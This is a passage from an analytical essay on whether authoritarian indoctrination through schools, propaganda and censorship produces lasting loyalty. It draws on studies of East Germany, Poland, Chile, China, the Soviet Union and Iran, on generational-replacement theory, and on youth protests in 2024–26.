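| Under later hardline rule | −.007* | −.006* |
| Under "post-totalitarian" rule | −.007* | −.008* |
| Under reformist rule | −.001 | .000 |

Childhood years had the more consistent effect, as the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts. But the question isn't settled, because *Communism's Shadow* (2017), a later book by the same researchers, reports that adult years mattered especially.

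Stalinism had little lasting effect on people's values on average, although Pop-Eleches and Tucker had expected it to have the most, because it had the heaviest propaganda and the most true believers to deliver it. It may have convinced some people and repelled others. The post-totalitarian period had a clear effect, even though few people by then believed in the ideology and most Party members had joined for their careers. Teachers can apparently influence values without being sincere, which fits Yurchak's account of Soviet citizens who ignored the speeches but took equality seriously.

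The effect was also weaker among Catholics and Protestants than among Orthodox Christians, perhaps because their churches had been less accommodating to the state. East Germany was the only country in which longer exposure did not reduce support for democracy, although it did reduce support for capitalism. Pop-Eleches and Tucker mention West German broadcasts and East Germany's absorption into West Germany as possible reasons, but they tested neither.

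In ZOiS's *The effects of living through communism* (2018), an interview about the book, Pop-Eleches says that attitudes were much the same in countries whose economies had collapsed and in countries that had done relatively well. He gives this as a reason to doubt that the hardship of the 1990s, rather than communism, turned people against markets.

### A bend at the birth year 1971

Older and younger East Germans differ in many ways besides schooling, so a simple comparison between them cannot isolate the effect of schooling. To address this, *The Gendered Persistence of Authoritarian Indoctrination* (Elsayed, Hilbig and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden bend in a trend.

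East Germans born between 1945 and 1971 all spent about twelve years in the country's schools. People born in 1971 were 18 and had just finished when the Wall fell in 1989. Each later birth year meant one year less of East German schooling, down to almost nothing for people born in 1984. A graph of schooling against birth year is therefore flat until 1971 and then slopes steadily downwards. Most other differences between the generations should change attitudes gradually, without a bend at any particular year. If the trend in attitudes also bends at 1971, schooling is the likeliest cause. The size of the effect is

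$$\text{effect of one more year} = \frac{\text{slope after 1971} - \text{slope before 1971}}{-1}$$

The denominator is −1 because people born one year later had one year less of East German schooling. In an invented example, support for capitalism rises by 1 percentage point per birth year before 1971 and by 5 points per birth year afterwards. Dividing the 4-point change in slope by −1 gives −4, so each year of East German schooling lowers support by 4 points.

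The first data came from the Leipzig youth institute, which surveyed about 5,000 East Germans in 1989 and 1990, just before reunification. One more year of schooling reduced support for capitalism by up to 4.1 percentage points. It also raised opposition to reunification and support for a reformed socialism by up to 6.7 points. The effects were similar for men and women.

Because this survey was done in 1989–90, its younger respondents had missed some communist lessons but had not yet had any Western ones. In any later survey, people with less East German schooling have also had more West German schooling, and either difference could explain their views.

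The early estimates are still less reliable than the later ones. Elsayed and colleagues advise caution because there were few respondents near the cut-off. The bend also falls at the age when people leave school and start work, which could itself change their opinions. Multiplying the effect by twelve would not give the total for a whole education, because the final school years contained the most ideology.

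Elsayed and colleagues looked for lasting effects in surveys from 2016 to 2019, one of which covered more than 614,000 voters. Men with more East German schooling were less satisfied with the market economy, less likely to call the old regime a dictatorship, and more likely to support the AfD, a radical-right party. Among women, the estimates were five to ten times smaller and none was statistically significant. The difference between men and women was significant for the market economy and the AfD (p = .039 and .037), but not for the dictatorship question (p = .074). West Germans of the same ages showed no change in trend at 1971, so the result is unlikely to come from something that affected all Germans.

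Why women changed and men did not is uncertain. East German schooling had no measurable effect on the later jobs or incomes of either sex. Military service cannot easily explain the difference, because men and women still agreed in 1989–90. Elsayed and colleagues think women may have adapted more readily to the new order. Their evidence, which they call only suggestive, is that younger East German women did increasingly better than men in school after reunification.

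The women's results show that teaching can take hold and later fade, while the men's show that it can last for a quarter of a century even in a country whose schools and media contradict it. A regime that stayed in power would not contradict its own teaching, so the men's results are a better guide to a closed society than the women's.

### What lessons did in Poland and Chile

After Stalin's death, Poland removed much of the ideology from its schools in 1954 and left the rest of the curriculum unchanged. Pupils no longer had to recite ideological poems or sing communist anthems. Children born early in a year started school later than those born at the end of the previous year, so they got one more year of the reformed lessons.

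*Political indoctrination at school has a lasting impact on children's future prospects* (Nicińska, 2024) describes a study by Nicińska, Costa-Font and García-Hombrados that compared such children in the 2002 census. Each additional year under the reformed curriculum raised the chance of finishing secondary school by 1.15 percentage points, of finishing higher education by 1.42, and of being in the labour force about fifty years later by 1.69. In a separate survey, people with less exposure to the old lessons held themselves more responsible, and the authorities less responsible, for how their lives had gone. But the reform made little difference to whether they held left-wing political views.

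The findings from Poland and East Germany on economic beliefs seem to conflict. One possible reason is that Polish children on both sides of the reform went on to live in a planned economy for more than thirty years. Everyday dependence on the state may have shaped their views of what governments should provide more than lessons did. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also list getting used to an all-encompassing state as one explanation for their East German results. If that explanation is right, a better tutor would add less than those results suggest.

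After its 1973 coup, Chile's military government rewrote the curriculum from the opposite political direction. Argote and Voytas (2025), in *The Anti-Left Legacy of the Pinochet Dictatorship*, compared people just young enough to have been taught the new curriculum with people who had just left school. According to *Pinochet’s School Curriculum Reduced Left Identification for Decades*, a summary of their study, those taught the new curriculum were less likely to call themselves left-wing decades later, especially if they had not been to college. They were no more likely to identify with the right or the centre, so the junta seems to have been better at discrediting its opponents than at winning supporters. More of those taught the new curriculum may have rejected all such labels, but the estimate is imprecise.

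### Do values outlast loyalty?

These results suggest that a regime can have a lasting effect on people's values even after they lose their loyalty to it. In East Germany, for example, young people's attachment to the state collapsed in the late 1980s, and the renamed ruling party won only 16 percent of the vote in the free election of March 1990. Yet seven years later, East Germans still wanted more from the state than West Germans did.

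Other cases fit less well. In 1988, after 15 years of military rule, 44 percent of Chilean voters wanted to keep Pinochet in office for another eight years. In Taiwan, more years of schooling under martial law made people more likely to vote for the party that had imposed it. Even in Germany, men with more communist schooling still view the old regime more favorably. Loyalty seems to vanish where the regime collapsed in disgrace and to last longer where the rulers negotiated or managed their own exit, though the evidence comes from very few countries.

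Among the lasting values, economic preferences are the best documented. Passivity has some support, including a weaker sense of personal responsibility in Poland and lower political activity in Taiwan. Distrust is the most doubtful. *How to explain the German East–West divide in support of a populist radical right party* (2026) reviews research finding that East Germans no longer differ from West Germans on whether democracy is legitimate in general, but that they trust institutions less and are less satisfied with how democracy works. Researchers commonly attribute this to a feeling of having been disadvantaged since reunification, which communist schooling could not have taught.

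Lasting support for strong rulers would be more useful to a future autocrat than a preference for state pensions. *Children of the State* (Lindskog and Carelli, 2024) analysed nearly 50,000 people in 29 European countries. More educated people generally showed less support for strong leaders and obedience, but the link was weaker where the curriculum had been ideological or teachers had to be loyal to the regime's ideology. When governments made school compulsory for longer, support for autocratic leadership fell, except in countries with authoritarian education systems. Ideological teaching may therefore remove the risk that educating people makes them less supportive of autocratic leadership, an effect the Chinese textbook study could not show.

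### How experience breaks belief

Gender equality is a rare case in which what communist regimes taught differed from what adults saw. Women gained access to education and jobs, but men kept the political leadership and family life stayed traditional. In the ZOiS interview, Pop-Eleches says that people who lived under communism as adolescents were more supportive of gender equality, while living under it as an adult had the opposite effect. His co-author Tucker adds that schools were probably where the regimes came closest to practising the equality they taught.

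A taught value can also turn people against the regime that taught it. In the summer of 1980 Poland's government raised meat prices, and strikes spread across the country. The strikers in Gdańsk demanded free trade unions, the closure of the special shops, and an end to the privileges of the police and Party officials. They had learned that a socialist state should treat workers equally, and they could see that theirs did not, so better teaching of equality would hardly have calmed them. About ten million people eventually joined the Solidarity trade union.

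Corruption does similar damage, and exposing it may not repair trust. Yuhua Wang and Bruce Dickson (2022) compared Chinese surveys from before and after Xi Jinping began his anti-corruption campaign. They found that the investigations reduced support for the regime, apparently by showing people how widespread corruption was.

Repression can make people distrust a regime while also deterring them from opposing it. Wang (2021) found that Chinese people who grew up where the Cultural Revolution had been most violent were, decades later, less trusting of national leaders but also less likely to protest. Rozenas and Zhukov (2019) found that people in the parts of Ukraine that suffered most in Stalin's famine of 1932–33 behaved more loyally towards Moscow when it could credibly punish them, and more rebelliously once that threat faded.

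In wartime, families can check some of the state's claims against events. Soviet newspapers initially described the soldiers sent to Afghanistan in 1979 as helping to build schools and plant trees, while parents received sealed zinc coffins. But war does not always weaken a government. Approval of Putin in polls by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, rose from 71 to 83 percent in the month after he invaded Ukraine, although fear may explain some of the increase.

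### When the official line changes: China's sent-down youth

A reversal of doctrine is different because the regime itself tells people that what they learned was false. Hardly anyone in China had learned the official doctrine more thoroughly than the Red Guards, the students who attacked Mao's supposed enemies early in the Cultural Revolution. In December 1968 Mao told educated young people to go to the countryside and learn from the peasants, and about 17 million urban youths eventually went. Many volunteered, believing they were continuing the revolution, but they found villages desperately poor after two decades of socialism and peasants who did not want more mouths to feed.

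Chinese textbooks had presented Lin Biao as a hero. He wrote the foreword to the little red book of Mao's quotations, and the Party's 1969 constitution named him as Mao's successor. In September 1971 he died in a plane crash in Mongolia, apparently while fleeing China, and the Party declared him a traitor. To prove it, officials circulated a coup plan that they attributed to his son's circle. The document compared Mao to a tyrannical emperor and described sending young people to the countryside as disguised forced labour. Officials expected readers to be outraged by the plotters, but many of the young people who had been sent there later recalled finding the description accurate, and dated their first serious doubts to that moment. To them, Lin's fall meant that Mao had either misjudged his closest comrade, and so could be wrong about other things, or had known all along and deceived them.

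In late 1978 tens of thousands of sent-down youths on state farms in Yunnan went on strike to go home, and the government gave in. Three years later a Party resolution called the Cultural Revolution the worst setback since 1949, which made much of what the strikers had learned at school officially an error.

The Party survived, partly because many of the young people sent to the countryside under Mao lost faith in Maoist politics but welcomed Deng's reforms. The same experience also produced some very loyal officials. Xi Jinping went to a poor village in Shaanxi at 15, after the Party had purged his father, and he applied repeatedly before it accepted him as a member. People who lived through similar hardship and were taught the same false doctrine evidently drew different conclusions.

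### Performance and the control of explanations

Defenders of the strong claim can reply that these regimes failed, and that a competent one would disappoint people less. Evidence from democracies supports this. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in surveys from more than 100 countries that living under democracy for longer strengthens support for it, but almost only where democratic governments have delivered growth, peace and fairly low corruption. If autocracies work the same way, adult experience under a regime that delivered those things would confirm what it had taught.

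However, support that depends on good results disappears when results turn bad, and no government has avoided every recession, epidemic and lost war. Good performance would lower the experience term in the simple model, but not to the near-zero level the strong claim requires.

A regime can also influence whom people blame. Rozenas and Denis Stukal (2019) examined years of economic reports on Russia's main state television channel. The channel reported bad news but tended to blame it on foreign governments and world markets, and it credited Russian leaders for good news. Under the Nazis, many Germans who despised their local Party bosses told one another that the Führer must not know what was going on. Chinese villagers have also tended to trust the central government much more than local officials. People who think this way can see plenty of corruption and stay loyal, because they blame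 someone below the ruler.

Such explanations work better for some experiences than for others. Few people can check why the price of oil fell, so a broadcaster has a lot of freedom in explaining it. But if the police beat a woman's brother, she knows what happened and will compare the official account with his. Television gives everyone the same excuse. An AI companion could offer her an explanation that fits her case, though it would still have to persuade her that her brother was lying.

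## Generational replacement as a cause of political change

A country's average opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind. Older people die, younger people reach adulthood, and if the two groups disagree, the average moves. Social scientists call this generational replacement. A regime that wants to end disaffection has to make sure each new cohort is at least as loyal as the one it replaces.

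### Why new generations see things differently

The sociologist Karl Mannheim set out the classic theory in his 1928 essay "The Problem of Generations". He asked readers to imagine a society in which one generation lived for ever and no other followed. Its members would probably keep their basic outlook, because they would interpret each new experience in light of their earliest ones. In real societies, new members keep encountering the inherited culture for the first time, which Mannheim called "fresh contact". They drop some of it and reinterpret the rest.

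Mannheim thought that people absorb most of their culture without noticing, rather than through deliberate teaching. They start to question it at about 17, when they begin to experiment with life for themselves. He also saw a difficulty for teachers, which is that each generation forms its outlook in struggles against particular opponents, and the teacher's opponents may not exist for the pupil. For example, a veteran of the revolution may have to explain the evils of landlords to children who have never seen one. Generations in between soften the difference, because young people deal mostly with adults only somewhat older than themselves.

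An AI tutor that gave every cohort the founders' answers would remove those intermediaries, but on Mannheim's account its lessons would seem more remote with each decade. A regime could let the tutor update its examples and the enemies it names, but the doctrine might then drift, as it does with human teachers.

Sharing a birth year does not make people think alike. Docupedia's *Generation, Generationality, Generational Research* lists Mannheim's three levels of generation. People share a generation status if they are the same age in the same society. They form a generation as an actuality if the same events also draw them in, and a generation unit if they respond to those events in the same way. Two units of one generation can be bitter enemies, and Mannheim rejected the idea that the young are naturally progressive.

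The demographer Norman Ryder developed the theory in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted 1985). He regarded new cohorts as both a threat to a society's stability and an opportunity to transform it. *Demographic Metabolism at Work* (Striessnig and Lutz, 2016) quotes his remark that a society of immortals would resemble "a stagnant pond", though Ryder added that replacement does not guarantee improvement. He argued that cohorts differ because the content of schooling changes, because young people influence one another, and because each cohort lives through different events. Of these, a regime directly controls only schooling. AI companions might give it some influence over what young people now learn from their friends, but it would still have little control over events.

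### Inglehart on growing up in security

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed a reason why younger cohorts in many rich countries should differ from older ones in the same way. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he argued that people value most what is in short supply, and that their priorities reflect the conditions of their youth. People who grew up in peace and prosperity should therefore take survival for granted and care more about freedom and self-expression.

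Inglehart asked people to choose the two most important of four goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting free speech. He classed people who chose the first two as materialists and those who chose the last two as postmaterialists. In six western European countries around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, but the two groups were about equal in size among the youngest. Surveys over the next three decades found little sign that these cohorts became more materialist with age.

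Harold Clarke and other critics pointed out that the list mentions prices but not jobs. Someone who worries about unemployment more than inflation may therefore look postmaterialist.

If Inglehart is right, an autocracy that makes its people secure has a long-term problem, because those who remember hunger may be grateful to it but their grandchildren want a say in how the country is run. But China has become far richer since 1980 without losing one-party rule, so any such effect is either slow or weak enough for a government to contain.

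### How fast replacement works

Repeated surveys make it possible to estimate how much of a change in opinion comes from replacement. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh's linear method fits this equation to the answers from all the surveys:

$$y = b_0 + b_1 \, \text{year} + b_2 \, \text{birth year} + e$$

Here *y* is a person's support for the government and *e* is individual variation. The coefficient $b_1$ is the yearly change in support among people born at the same time, and $b_2$ is the difference associated with being born one year later. The change between two surveys is then approximately

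$$\Delta y \approx b_1 (T_2 - T_1) + b_2 (\bar{C}_2 - \bar{C}_1)$$

where *T* is the survey year and $\bar{C}$ is the average birth year of the adults in it. The first term is change within cohorts, and the second is replacement.

Suppose support falls by 0.1 points a year within each birth cohort and is 0.4 points lower for each later birth year. Over 20 years, the average adult's birth year might rise by only 15 because people are living longer. Change within cohorts would then lower support by 2 points, and replacement would lower it by 6.

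*Where does social change come from?* (Firebaugh, 1992) studied the American trend away from traditional attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Population turnover and individuals changing their minds both contributed substantially. Turnover contributed steadily, while the contribution of individual change varied erratically from one survey to the next.

A rougher calculation needs no regression. Suppose 1.5 percent of adults die each year and an equal number come of age. If 60 percent of those who die supported the regime and 40 percent of the newcomers do, support changes by

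$$0.015 \times (40 - 60) = -0.3 \text{ points a year}$$

If 1.5% of the population is replaced each year and support for the regime is 20 points lower among newcomers than among those who die, support falls by 6 points in 20 years. Schooling that narrowed the gap to 5 points would reduce the loss to 1.5 points. Even if everyone who died was loyal and every newcomer was hostile, support could fall by only 1.5 points a year. This limit is higher in countries with many children, such as Madagascar, where about half the population is under 20.

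Generational replacement often explains less than half of a change in political attitudes. Davis, in *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, found that the share of Americans' answers that were tolerant of Communists and atheists rose by about 23 percentage points between 1954 and 1972–73. Replacement itself accounted for about 5 of those points, and the better education of later cohorts for another 4.

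Forecasts based on generational replacement are more accurate for attitudes that people rarely change. Researchers used surveys from 1996 and 2004 to project how many EU citizens would feel European as well as their own nationality. Striessnig and Lutz checked the projection against data from 2013 and found that it held up, despite the economic crisis in between.

### Ageing, events and generations

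A gap between young and old can have more than one cause. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* distinguishes three: changes over a person's life (age effects), the events of particular years (period effects), and differences between people born at different times (cohort effects). Researchers cannot fully separate these effects, a problem Ghitza and colleagues had to work around in their study of voting.

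A survey might find that people born in a given year are, on average, 1 point less loyal to the regime than people born a year earlier. Later cohorts may be permanently less loyal, in which case support will fall as they replace older ones. Or everyone may gain a point of loyalty each year as they get jobs, have children and have more to lose. In that case, today's students will be as loyal as today's pensioners by the time they reach the same age, and generational replacement will not change overall support.

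More surveys do not remove the ambiguity. According to *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023), raising the slopes for age and cohort by any amount and lowering the slope for period by the same amount fits the data exactly as well. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) gives an example from American party loyalties. Suppose the times push everyone 1 point a year towards the Democrats, ageing pushes them 1 point a year towards the Republicans, and each cohort starts out 1 point more Republican than the last. The three trends cancel out, and a survey would find no differences between any groups in any year.

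Firebaugh's equation has the same problem. If ageing alone explained the loyalty gap, the equation would show a loss from replacement and an equal gain within cohorts. Only straight-line trends are ambiguous in this way. Researchers can identify sudden bends, so the bend at birth year 1971 was useful evidence about East German schooling.

Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, report that Ryder considered the separation "a question without an answer". He preferred to describe how each cohort changed as it aged and then compare the cohorts. Fosse and Winship did this for Americans' attachment to political parties and found that attachment grew stronger as each cohort aged but was weaker in each new cohort.

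### The last Soviet generations

The Soviet government did not allow independent surveys of political opinion, so some of the best evidence on Soviet cohorts comes from people who left. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Interview Project questioned 2,793 recent emigrants to the United States about their last normal years before deciding to emigrate. *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* (Millar 1984) describes how the researchers protected respondents' identities, partly by keeping in Canada the list that linked names to answers. Almost 80 percent of those approached took part.

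The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 (very satisfied) to 4 (very dissatisfied).

| Age in last normal years | Standard of living | Housing | Goods | Job | Medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 31 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 3.44 | 2.08 | 2.48 |
| 31–40 | 2.48 | 2.30 | 3.40 | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| 41–54 | 2.38 | 2.17 | 3.20 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| Over 54 | 2.28 | 2.14 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.07 |

Younger and better educated people were generally less satisfied. Professionals ranked their own living standards higher than other workers ranked theirs, but were less content with them. A Harvard project in the early 1950s had interviewed Soviet citizens whom the war had left in western Europe, and its results were quite different. The people who had done best materially were the least dissatisfied, and the young and well educated were the most supportive of the system.

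The reversal helps because one survey alone could not separate the effect of being young from the effect of belonging to a particular generation. If being young made people critical, the young should have been critical in both projects. But the two groups of emigrants also differed. Most of those in the later project were Jewish, and many educated Jews had faced discrimination at work and in university admissions. All of them had chosen to leave, so their level of discontent is weak evidence about the people who stayed.

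Donna Bahry used the same interviews to study what people had done, because she expected them to remember actions better than opinions. She separated compliant activity, such as election work, from nonconformist behaviour, such as joining strikes or unsanctioned study groups, and found more nonconformity among the younger cohorts. Brian Silver found that the young and the educated were also less supportive of the regime's norms, including state control of the economy. Even so, Millar reports that the emigrants overwhelmingly preferred public to private financing of health care.

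Replacement was much faster in the Soviet leadership than in the population. Three elderly leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and Gorbachev took over at 54. At the Party congress a year later, about two fifths of the Central Committee's full members were new. Only 7.5 percent of adults would have been replaced in the five years since the previous congress, at a rate of 1.5 percent a year. Many of Gorbachev's allies had begun their careers during Khrushchev's thaw, when the Party first admitted some of Stalin's crimes.

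The reformers' age did not make reform inevitable. Three leaders of the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, Gennady Yanayev, Valentin Pavlov and Boris Pugo, were born in 1937, six years after him. They were teenagers when Stalin died, yet they tried to save the old system. In Mannheim's terms, the reformers and plotters were rival units of neighbouring generations.

### Young people who share their elders' views

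In the 1990s many people expected generational replacement to make Russia democratic. *Generational Change in Russia* describes how American policymakers placed their hopes in the young, who would enjoy the benefits of reform without having suffered its worst hardships. The political scientist Michael McFaul found that 59 percent of Russians under 30 wanted economic reform to continue, but less painfully. Even so, among people under 40, those who wanted the state to own all property outnumbered those who wanted it all in private hands by four to one.

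Eurozine's *Generation Putin* reports that later surveys showed young Russians returning to Soviet-era conformism, partly in the form of passivity and cynicism. Castaneda's (2016) student-journal article, *Why Are Russian Youth Less Supportive of Democracy than Older Generations?*, examined the pattern using survey data from 2011. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Russia's 'Generation Z'* found that fewer than a fifth of young people reported any interest in politics. Such low interest can suit a regime, but it does not mean that young people are loyal to it.

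Children who entered Russian schools in the 1990s were taught far less official doctrine than their parents had been, so schooling does not fully explain the disappointment either. They also grew up amid crime, unpaid wages and a financial collapse, which many associated with democracy.

Alastair Iain Johnston (2017) found that younger people in Beijing expressed less nationalism than their elders in surveys between 1998 and 2015, but Jessica Chen Weiss (2019) found that younger Chinese people were more likely to favour a tough foreign policy. National pride and willingness to use force may be different attitudes, and neither measures support for the Party.

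### Changes too fast for replacement

The Soviet and Romanian regimes fell too quickly for generational replacement to be the main cause. Less than seven years passed between Gorbachev's appointment and the end of the Soviet Union in December 1991. If 1.5 percent of adults are replaced each year, only about a tenth of Soviet adults would have reached adulthood in that time. In Romania, Nicolae Ceaușescu fled six days after the first protests in Timișoara. People who were already adults must have changed their minds or stopped hiding what they thought.

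Survey answers in Iran have changed at a similar speed. Schools there have taught the principles of the Islamic Republic since soon after the 1979 revolution. In a 2015 government survey, about 31 percent of Iranians favoured separating religion from the state. In the 2023 survey, which leaked to the press, about 73 percent did. Replacement at 1.5 percent a year could account for at most 12 points of the 42-point rise, and doubling the rate for Iran's younger population would still leave nearly half of the rise unexplained. Some people may only have become more willing to tell an official interviewer the truth, in which case the 2015 figure considerably understated disaffection.

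Taiwan changed more slowly and under freer conditions. National Chengchi University has asked Taiwan's residents about their identity since 1992, when about 18 percent called themselves Taiwanese rather than Chinese or both. By the early 2020s, more than 60 percent did. At the same rate of replacement, 45 percent of adults would be replaced in thirty years. That could account for the whole rise only if nearly every new adult identified as solely Taiwanese and almost none of those who died had, so older people evidently changed how they identified too.

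Mishler et al. (2007) describe the theory that people in authoritarian societies learn to support the regime almost from birth, and that this support is slow to change. Their study of Russia after communism found differences between generations, but Russians of all ages also revised their views as the economy and the government's performance changed. A regime that wins over each new generation can therefore still lose support among all generations at once.

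### The youth-led protests of 2024 to 2026

Protesters in their teens and twenties helped bring down several governments in little more than a year. The immediate causes were mostly more practical than a change in values between generations, though news coverage often called the movements "Gen Z" protests.

- **Bangladesh, 2024.** Students objected when a court restored a rule that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died during the unrest. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled on 5 August after 15 years in power.
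- **Nepal, 2025.** The government blocked 26 social media platforms in September, while young people were sharing videos of politicians' children living in luxury. Nineteen people died on the first day of protests, and the prime minister resigned the next day.
- **Madagascar, 2025.** Protests began in September over water and power cuts. An elite army unit sided with the crowds, and its colonel took power in October.

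In Morocco, young protesters complained in 2025 that the state was building World Cup stadiums while hospitals lacked staff. Bulgaria's government resigned that December after young people took a prominent part in protests over its budget and corruption. Later that month, Tehran shopkeepers began protesting the collapse of Iran's currency. Students joined them, many in the crowds demanded an end to the Islamic Republic, and security forces killed thousands of people in January 2026.

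Jobs, electricity and hospitals are what Inglehart would call materialist concerns, and most of these protesters had grown up without the security that his theory requires. But they also demanded accountability and an end to inherited privilege. The two kinds of demand are hard to separate when a graduate cannot find work and believes that jobs go to ministers' relatives. Surveys of the same cohorts from before the protests could show whether young people's values had changed first or their grievances had simply become worse.

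A young crowd at a protest is also weak evidence of a new generation's values. Students have led protests in many periods, partly because they have free time, live close together and rarely have children to support. This is an age effect, and the same people may no longer protest when they are 40.

Nepal had competitive elections, and Madagascar's government had no all-embracing ideology, so neither case tests the power of indoctrination. Bangladesh is somewhat closer to a test. Hasina's government promoted an official history in which her father, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, led the nation to independence, and a 21-year-old protester in 2024 had spent almost all their school years under her government. In July Hasina asked whether government jobs should go to the grandchildren of *razakars*, the Bengalis who had collaborated with Pakistan in 1971. In the official history, this was the worst insult.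 That night students at Dhaka University marched through the campus chanting that they were razakars. Many of them still honoured the independence war and accused Hasina of betraying what people had fought for.

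## Outside information and young people in closed societies

A regime can supply its own explanation for a shortage or a lost war, but people may hear a different one from abroad. Governments have jammed radio stations, blocked websites and searched luggage to prevent this. Caplan's dilemma assumes that foreign information seriously damages the regime when it gets through. That happens only if several steps succeed in turn.

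A foreign television drama might change the mind of a 19-year-old whose textbooks taught her that ordinary people in capitalist countries live in misery.

1. She has to be able to get it. A jammed signal or a border guard may stop her.
2. She has to want it. She may prefer a comedy made at home.
3. She has to believe what she sees. She may take the heroine's full refrigerator for a stage prop.
4. She has to compare it with her own life and hold her government responsible for the difference. She may instead enjoy the story and forget her troubles for an hour.
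5. She has to learn that other people have seen it and drawn the same conclusion. Otherwise she may keep her doubts to herself, or decide that she is the one who is wrong.

The first four are enough to make her disaffected, while the last has more to do with whether anyone acts on disaffection. Censors usually restrict access to information, but the best experiment on the subject suggests that people's interest in it matters at least as much.

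### Free internet access in Beijing

China blocks many foreign websites with the Great Firewall. Software that bypasses it costs a few dollars a month, but only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly bought such software in the 2010s. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested the effect of giving students this software for free.

They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in late 2015, most of them at one of the country's most elite universities. They set aside 331 who already used such software and randomly gave two thirds of the others a free subscription for 18 months. A random two thirds also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. In the first two months, the encouragement consisted only of newsletters about foreign news sites. In the next two, it included quizzes, worth $2.50 a round, whose answers were on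 the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. In April 2017, 1,372 students completed the final survey.

Free access alone led very few students to read foreign news regularly. According to Chen and Yang (2018), a draft of the same paper, 55 percent of the students who got only the subscription activated it, and about a quarter of those soon stopped using it. Fewer than 5 percent of the remaining users regularly read foreign news, which works out to at most about 2 in every 100 students who got only the subscription.

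The quizzes changed what students read, but the newsletters made no visible difference. Students with both access and encouragement still spent an average of 3.4 minutes a week on the New York Times site after the payments ended, and they more than doubled their usual reading in the week the Panama Papers revealed the offshore wealth of politicians' families. When the free subscription ran out, 23 percent paid to renew it. The table compares these students with those who had not been reading foreign news.

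| Outcome after 18 months | Difference |
|---|---|
| Correct answers about censored news (out of 7) | +0.9 |
| Trust in the central government (0–10) | −1.6 |
| Satisfaction with the government's economic record (0–10) | −1.3 |
| Satisfaction with its political record (0–10) | −1.3 |
| Forecast of China's growth in 2017 | −0.9 points |
| Share planning graduate study abroad | +13.5 points |
| Taking part in protests or local elections | No detectable change |

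Across all outcomes combined, the middle student in this group moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile. Chen and Yang calculated a median persuasion rate of about 45 percent, compared with 8 percent for the new politics textbooks, which similar students had studied for three years. The two studies' questions differed, and the higher rate applies only to students who actually used the software. Even so, a few minutes of foreign news a week seems to have changed students' views more than a rewritten curriculum did. The effects were larger among students who initially viewed the government more favourably, so their earlier beliefs did little to prevent their views from changing.

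Some of these students' new beliefs were wrong. Their forecasts for the Shanghai stock market were too pessimistic, and their forecasts for American growth were further from the recent rate than other students' forecasts. They had apparently begun to trust a new source and picked up its tone as well as its facts.

Fear was probably not the reason so few of them had looked before, since $2.50 was enough to overcome it, and most participants used the software to view pornography although they knew that it logged their activity. Fewer than 1 percent said they had never heard of censorship, so a lack of awareness does not explain it either. The most likely explanation is that they thought foreign news would add little to what they already read, though Chen and Yang cannot rule out that the quizzes created a habit. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to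 look.

The students passed on little of what they learned. If one student knew about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang used this estimate to simulate giving the software to every student. Access alone would raise the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers by 3 points, whereas access and encouragement together would raise it to 98 percent. The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, which is unlikely. It still suggests that China's censorship can work despite many ways around it, as long as few people care to use them.

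Two details bear on the succession problem. Students who already had the software came from richer and politically better connected families, so the people most likely to govern China one day were also the most likely to be getting information from abroad. And the students who lost trust in the government planned to leave the country rather than try to change it. A state that lets them emigrate loses their skills, but it also has fewer critics at home.

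### What East Germans watched

Most East Germans could pick up West German television, in their own language, with an ordinary aerial, and by the 1980s the great majority watched it regularly. The main exception was the Dresden district in the south-east, which other East Germans called the "valley of the clueless" because it was too far from the transmitters.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, therefore compared places. They used a survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans by the Leipzig youth institute, carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. In its simplest form, their estimate is

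$$\text{effect of watching} = \frac{\text{support elsewhere} - \text{support in Dresden}}{\text{share watching elsewhere} - \text{share watching in Dresden}}$$

Suppose average support for the regime was 0.13 points higher outside Dresden, and the share of people who ever watched was 65 percentage points higher. Dividing 0.13 by 0.65 gives an effect of 0.2 points.

Kern and Hainmueller found that Western television raised support for the East German regime by about 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, contrary to the conventional view that it had undermined communism. Viewers were more convinced of Marxism-Leninism, felt more attached to East Germany, and were more likely to agree with how it was governed. The method only works if nothing besides poor reception made Dresden less loyal. The district was not unusual in its housing, pollution or incomes, or in how it had voted in 1946,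 and a comparison using Greifswald, a northern town with equally poor reception, gave a similar result.

The best explanation is escapism. Watching West German television made people considerably more satisfied with their leisure (by 0.4 points on a five-point scale), and surveys found that they watched mainly for entertainment. It may also have put some viewers off the West by showing them unemployment and crime, but the evidence for that is weaker. Either way, viewers didn't make the unfavourable comparison between East Germany and the West that should have damaged the regime.

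Applications to emigrate support the same conclusion. Within the Dresden district, people in counties without reception applied about twice as often as people in counties with at least some reception. Officials in the town of Weissenberg begged to keep an illegal satellite dish, saying that residents had become more content and withdrawn all their applications. They may have exaggerated to avoid a fight with their neighbours, but the Politburo largely legalized private dishes in August 1988. Reception can't have been the only influence, though, because East Berlin had excellent reception and the second-highest application rate of the eight districts studied.

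The comparison between districts also can't measure any loss of loyalty that Western news caused everywhere, since that news reached Dresden too, through relatives and colleagues. The Leipzig surveys recorded falling attachment to the state among young people across the country in those same months. Television may have made life under the regime more bearable without making the regime more secure.

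### When viewers could check the news

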